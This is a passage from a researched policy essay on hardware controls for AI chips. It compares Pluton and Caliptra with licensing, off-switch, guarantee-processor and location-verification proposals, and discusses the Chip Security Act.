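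According to the Nvidia brief, the H100 has firmware verification and rollback protection, so Petrie infers that it also has the secure memory that rollback protection needs. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment could happen within a year. These estimates are uncertain because the details of Nvidia's design are not public.

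Petrie would have a regulator approve licences, because a manufacturer might hesitate to refuse its own customers. But the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could replace that key or remove the licence check in a later update. With Pluton also, whoever signs the firmware ultimately controls what the processor does. To have independent control, a regulator would need some power over firmware updates as well as licences.

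### How long would the licences last?

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. If the chip runs continuously at 2 GHz, which is an assumed speed, the licence lasts for

10^15 cycles ÷ (2 × 10^9 cycles per second) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 17,000 new licences a day. Software could easily issue that many, but it is harder to make each chip keep a record of the licences it has used.

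Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable for recording used licences, because an owner could copy its contents before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards so that the chip accepts the licence again. Signing the record does not help, since the old record also has a valid signature. In Petrie's more secure option, the chip burns a spare e-fuse for each licence.

Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. With 100, it could accept licences for about 580 days in total. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts around three years. To cover that period with 100 fuses, each licence would have to last 11 days, or about 1.9 × 10^15 cycles. With 10 fuses, each would have to last almost four months. Longer licences weaken the scheme, because a regulator that stops issuing them must wait for current ones to expire.

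In Petrie's minimal design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off, which makes the shortage of fuses worse. If a chip with 5.8-day licences restarted every three days, it would use up its 100 fuses in 300 days. To save the unused allowance, the chip would need secure rewritable memory, and with that it would not need fuses to count licences.

Pluton would have the same limitation. *TALUS* (2023), a technical report on combining TEEs with security processors, compares Pluton with separate TPM chips. A separate TPM has protected storage that can hold secure counters, while Pluton has no secure storage of its own apart from programmable fuses. In this respect, the older TPM is a better model for a licensing scheme than Pluton.

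Petrie's alternative does not need the record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the owner sends the request to the regulator for a signature. Like the nonce in remote attestation, the random data prevents the owner from reusing an old reply. This method needs no fuses, but it makes the system more complex, and no chip could restart until the regulator replied. An outage at the regulator could leave a whole data centre idle.

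Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator require proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a secure clock so that unused licences expire on a fixed date, but this would need hardware that a firmware update cannot add.

### Is Caliptra a closer precedent?

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into data-centre chips. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia back it. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find vulnerabilities in such components, describes Caliptra's boot process. ROM code that nobody can change runs first and loads a small piece of updatable code, which then loads the main firmware. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, like Pluton's newer firmware.

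Caliptra's attestation differs from a TPM's because the hash of each start-up stage helps to determine the keys that the stage receives. In simplified form:

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of the next stage)

A key derivation function (KDF) produces a new secret without revealing the old one. If somebody alters the firmware, the hash changes, so the altered firmware gets different keys and cannot sign reports with the keys of the genuine version. A TPM would instead keep the same attestation key and reveal the change through the values in its registers.

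The second version of Caliptra adds a control unit that receives firmware updates for the rest of the chip. This brings it closer to CNAS's module, which has to check more than its own firmware. *Mjolnir* also describes OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for roots of trust that serve a whole server. These roots of trust hold the server's other components in reset until they have verified each component's firmware, so they can stop hardware from starting, but they do this to protect the server's operator.

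*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that would check everything passing between an AI chip and the outside world. The paper suggests building it by extending Caliptra or OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust. The processor could block the AI chip unless the chip's owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months.

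Caliptra could supply a guarantee processor's identity and secure boot, but the processor's designers would have to add the computing power, the meters and the rules. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the calculations of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would take roughly 1/192 of the whole chip's computing power. Components like Caliptra and Pluton are designed to handle keys and signatures, which is a much smaller job.

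Caliptra is a closer engineering precedent for AI chips than Pluton. It is meant for data-centre chips, outsiders can inspect its design, and its backers include Nvidia, which makes the AI chips that most proposals target. How close it is in practice depends on how many AI chips contain it, which the companies' support does not establish. Pluton is the better guide to conflicts between a chip's owner and whoever writes its firmware. PC makers and Linux users found ways to refuse Pluton that CNAS's module would have to prevent, whereas data-centre operators generally want a root of trust such as Caliptra to work.

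## Where does the comparison with AI chips break down?

Pluton is a poor guide to AI chips when the attacker is the chip's owner. On a Windows PC, it protects the owner against thieves and malware, but a control on an AI chip may have to withstand attacks by the owner, which could be a state with its own laboratories. The two cases also differ in who controls the firmware and whether manufacturers have to accept the technology. One company writes and authorises Pluton's firmware, and PC makers could leave Pluton off. Researchers have proposed solutions to most of these problems, but several depend on hardware that nobody has built.

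### When the owner is the attacker

The Xbox One is a closer case than the PC, because Microsoft designed that version of Pluton to resist players who wanted to run copied games. But keeping them out is easier than keeping out a government trying to get around export controls, which would have far more at stake. Rohlf (2024) makes a similar point about the iPhone, whose security processor has largely withstood attack in recent years. A government would spend much more on breaking an AI chip than anyone spends on unlocking a phone, so Rohlf assumes it would find and exploit any flaw.

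How strong a control has to be depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne consider four cases for their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposal, which would put a guarantee processor beside each AI chip.

| Purpose | Attacker | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | An AI company that wants to avoid detection | A few trusted employees |
| Verifying a treaty | A state that cheats in secret | Possibly hundreds of specialists |
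| Enforcing a treaty | A state that may break it openly | Possibly thousands of experts |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Outsiders or rogue employees | One compromised device may be enough |

The estimate for domestic regulation may be too low. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve few people because any of them might become a whistleblower, but their own example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, involved dozens of employees.

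Security hardware has often failed against weaker opponents than these. The AMD flaws that made BitLocker PINs much faster to guess are a recent example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists repeated attacks on SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs from the rest of a computer, and treats that history as a warning. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not even claim that its early version of confidential computing, which provides a TEE for its AI chips, could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

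Some devices have better physical protection than Pluton. Pluton's boot ROM on the Ryzen 6000 has a Level 2 certificate. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, Level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per additional device.

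The cost of defeating a control matters more than whether an attack is possible at all. Rohlf argues that this cost must be very high and rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A control that can be defeated through a firmware bug fails this test, because an attacker who has found the bug once can use it on every chip. A control that forces the attacker to extract a different key from each chip does much better. At a hypothetical $10,000 per chip, unlocking ten chips would cost $100,000, but unlocking 100,000 would cost $1 billion. Such a control could stop a state from building a large secret data centre even if the state's engineers could unlock any single chip.

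Flaws are also harder to fix when the chip's owner is hostile. PC owners usually want a Pluton flaw fixed, while someone with a smuggled AI chip would rather keep the flaw. A licence that requires current firmware can force an update only while the licence check works, so a flaw in the check itself might be impossible to fix on chips an adversary already holds.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

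An attacker who gets past a single security processor gets past everything that depends on it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to avoid this by scattering thousands of small security blocks across each AI chip. Every block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and it refuses to perform its operation.
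2. The block generates a nonce of 128 random bits, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that grants licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops again.

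This is a form of offline licensing that needs neither a fuse for each licence nor a secret on the chip, so an attacker who reads out the block's contents learns nothing useful. Most of the block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use

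10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Petrie argues that the blocks reverse the advantage of the attacker, who normally needs to find only one weakness. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, and has to disable all 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie also wants to place each block's security circuits next to the circuits they control, so that any attempt to alter them risks ruining the chip.

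The calculation fails if the blocks share a weakness, because ten thousand copies of a faulty design are no safer than one. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that don't use random numbers and some that don't use cryptography. A block without random numbers would need to record each licence in permanent memory, and about 2,000 one-time bits would cover daily licences for five years. Manufacturers could design new chips with enough fuses for this, but a shortage of fuses would still limit licensing on existing chips.

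The licensing authority's private key remains a single point of failure. Anyone who stole it could license every chip, and anyone who destroyed all copies would shut every chip down permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in different places, requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, and giving each batch of chips a different key. Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Resisting a state is a more ambitious goal, and Petrie does not claim to have achieved it.

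### Sealing the hardware

Ansari points out that Petrie's blocks have no single protective boundary, while a guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure. The two approaches could work together, since Petrie includes secure enclosures among the blocks' defences.

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if inspectors can visit and the aim is to verify what the owner has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring, and estimate that this would take two to ten person-years. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but secretly breaking the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips would be much harder than breaking one.

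If the owner might openly defy the rules, evidence of tampering comes too late. A tamper-responsive enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner reaches the controls. Sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure wall, detect a breach and trigger a mechanism that destroys essential circuits. A battery keeps the sensors running when the owner cuts the power.

Both kinds of enclosure are harder to fit around an AI chip than around a small security processor. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. AI hardware also breaks down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops. Technicians need to open machines to repair them, which an enclosure is meant to prevent. Petrie and Aarne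 suggest sealing in spare chips so that a group of chips can keep working after a few fail, but this adds cost and does not suit every network layout.

### Several signatures instead of one

Pluton accepts firmware that Microsoft has authorised. Rival states would be unlikely to accept a similar arrangement for their AI chips, because whoever controlled the updates could weaken the rules for itself or shut down everyone else's chips. Under flexHEG, a chip would install an update only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it. The chip's guarantee processor would compute the update's hash, check each signature against a list of approved public keys, and count the valid ones, ignoring duplicates. If the rule required five signatures out of seven, at least three parties would have to withhold their signatures to block an update.

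Major states would probably demand a veto over changes to the rules. *Part III* of the flexHEG series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a version in which every approving state must sign a change. Because chips would need regular updates to keep running, one state could threaten to stop the others' chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, a majority could extend the current rules while the disagreement continued. An operating licence would need a signature from only one of the major states, so disabling a chip would require all of them to refuse.

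These rules protect against abuse by making restrictions hard to impose. This is also their main drawback, because the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the restrictions can be. The rules could also delay or block urgent repairs. Microsoft can fix a flaw in Pluton on its own, while a flexHEG fix might need the signature of a state that was exploiting the flaw.

Shared signatures give little protection if one party has hidden a back door in the design. Aarne and Petrie recommend an open design in which participants justify each choice to the others. They warn that commercial security processors, which companies develop under time pressure for less demanding uses, would often be too weak for a treaty. States that could not agree on one design might fit two processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differed, but both blocs would still need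 to trust the enclosure.

### Checking what the factory made

An open design does not prove that a finished chip matches it, because a factory could add or change circuits. Aarne and Petrie propose having several parties watch the factory, sending chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and taking a random sample of finished devices apart to photograph their circuits. If inspectors sample a fraction *p* of the devices and *n* of them are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is

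1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When inspectors sample one device in a thousand, they have a 10% chance of picking an altered one if 100 have been altered, 63% if 1,000 have, and more than 99.99% if 10,000 have. Sampling therefore works well against a state that needs thousands of altered chips to train a model in secret, but does little against a thief who needs only one altered device to copy a model. The inspectors must also be able to recognise the alteration.

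*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available techniques and concludes that none gives sufficient protection alone. It recommends layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral bodies that could verify production without exposing manufacturers' secrets. Pluton offers no precedent for this, because its users simply trust AMD, Intel or Qualcomm to have made the chip correctly.

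### Controls that buyers cannot decline

Dell could decline Pluton and still sell Windows PCs. If a government made chip controls mandatory, neither the manufacturer nor the buyer would have that choice. Rohlf compares such controls to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that media companies use to restrict copying, because both use attestation and tamper detection to enforce an outsider's rules on the owner's device. Rohlf also argues that unless every sufficiently powerful chip has the control, an adversary will get chips without it, and China was already investing heavily in making its own.

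Lennart Heim, who researches how to govern AI through computing power, has also had reservations. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues' judgement that TEEs could not yet verify a workload in detail without someone seeing the customer's code or data, although the technology was getting closer. In a 2024 paper, Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". These doubts are about whether the technology is ready, whereas Rohlf's comparison with DRM would apply even if it worked perfectly.

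Chip controls also raise civil-liberties concerns, because a system for restricting computation could serve political ends. Aarne and Petrie concede that a global system would have significant potential for abuse. They would keep enforcement off personal devices, let users see what they were being asked to prove, and possibly guarantee a minimum amount of computing that no later rule could take away. But nobody could force a repair if that protected minimum turned out to have a security flaw.

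In August 2025, Nvidia objected to hardware controls on AI chips with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company has a commercial interest in avoiding these controls, but the security concern is real. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state could use hidden flaws in a chip's controls to sabotage another country's AI hardware.

Cost is a weaker objection for AI chips than for most others. Petrie and Aarne treat an increase of 1–2% in total cost as the usual limit, or 5% if regulation requires the control. *Trusted Chips*, a paper from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that microcontrollers, processors and non-volatile memory make up only 20–30% of the semiconductor market, and that on-chip security features are not technically feasible for much of the rest. This limit does not apply to AI chips, which are processors. *Trusted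 Chips* also argues that "trusted chips" solve the wrong problem, because export controls are meant to keep products away from adversaries, not to ensure the quality of what allies buy. This is a fair criticism of the label, but a chip that reports its location would address the export problem directly.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have focused on where chips are located. On 15 May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved the bill 42 to 0, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

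One way to comply would be to check the chip's location by measuring signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could support such a system for less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if an attacker can extract the chip's key and answer from somewhere else, so it needs key protection like Pluton's.

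The bill does not require this method. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version of March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for inspections unless the inspections were random or came at very short notice. The criticism is sound, and Petrie and Aarne rely on random inspections for the same reason. The committee also gave the department up to a year to impose the main requirement, compared with 180 days in the version that Legis1 describes.

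The bill is much milder than a requirement for an off-switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the law does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". If the final text keeps this clause, Nvidia's slogan does not describe the bill accurately. Opponents can still reasonably worry about a later law, because Aarne and Petrie themselves suggest that chips with renewable licences could be disabled when inspectors do not find them where they should be.

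Industry opposition has been less united in private than in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word.

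Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said in his written testimony that Nvidia had deployed its own technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia therefore accepts some monitoring of its chips. But because the system is voluntary, Nvidia remains in charge of it, much as PC makers could still choose whether to use Pluton.

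The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In November, Newsroom America had listed it as one of three chip bills that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill. Committee chairman Tim Scott then gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). These were presumably the same three, but Congress had not yet published the final text.

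### Which mechanisms are least mature?

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, using published research and taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table gives examples from each level.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
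| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip meters, embedded off-switches, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, limits on connections between chips |

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are therefore among the least developed. Joint approval of training runs resembles flexHEG's joint approval of updates, but the low rating only partly applies. Counting signatures on an update is simple enough that Petrie and Aarne give the procedure in a few lines of code. Joint control of training would also need rules for choosing the signatories, protecting their keys and dealing with a signatory who does not respond. Nobody has tested such a system.

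Time is also a constraint. After the development work that CNAS expects, deploying on-chip controls widely would take about four more years, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Such controls are practical partly because only a few companies can make advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken over a similar period.
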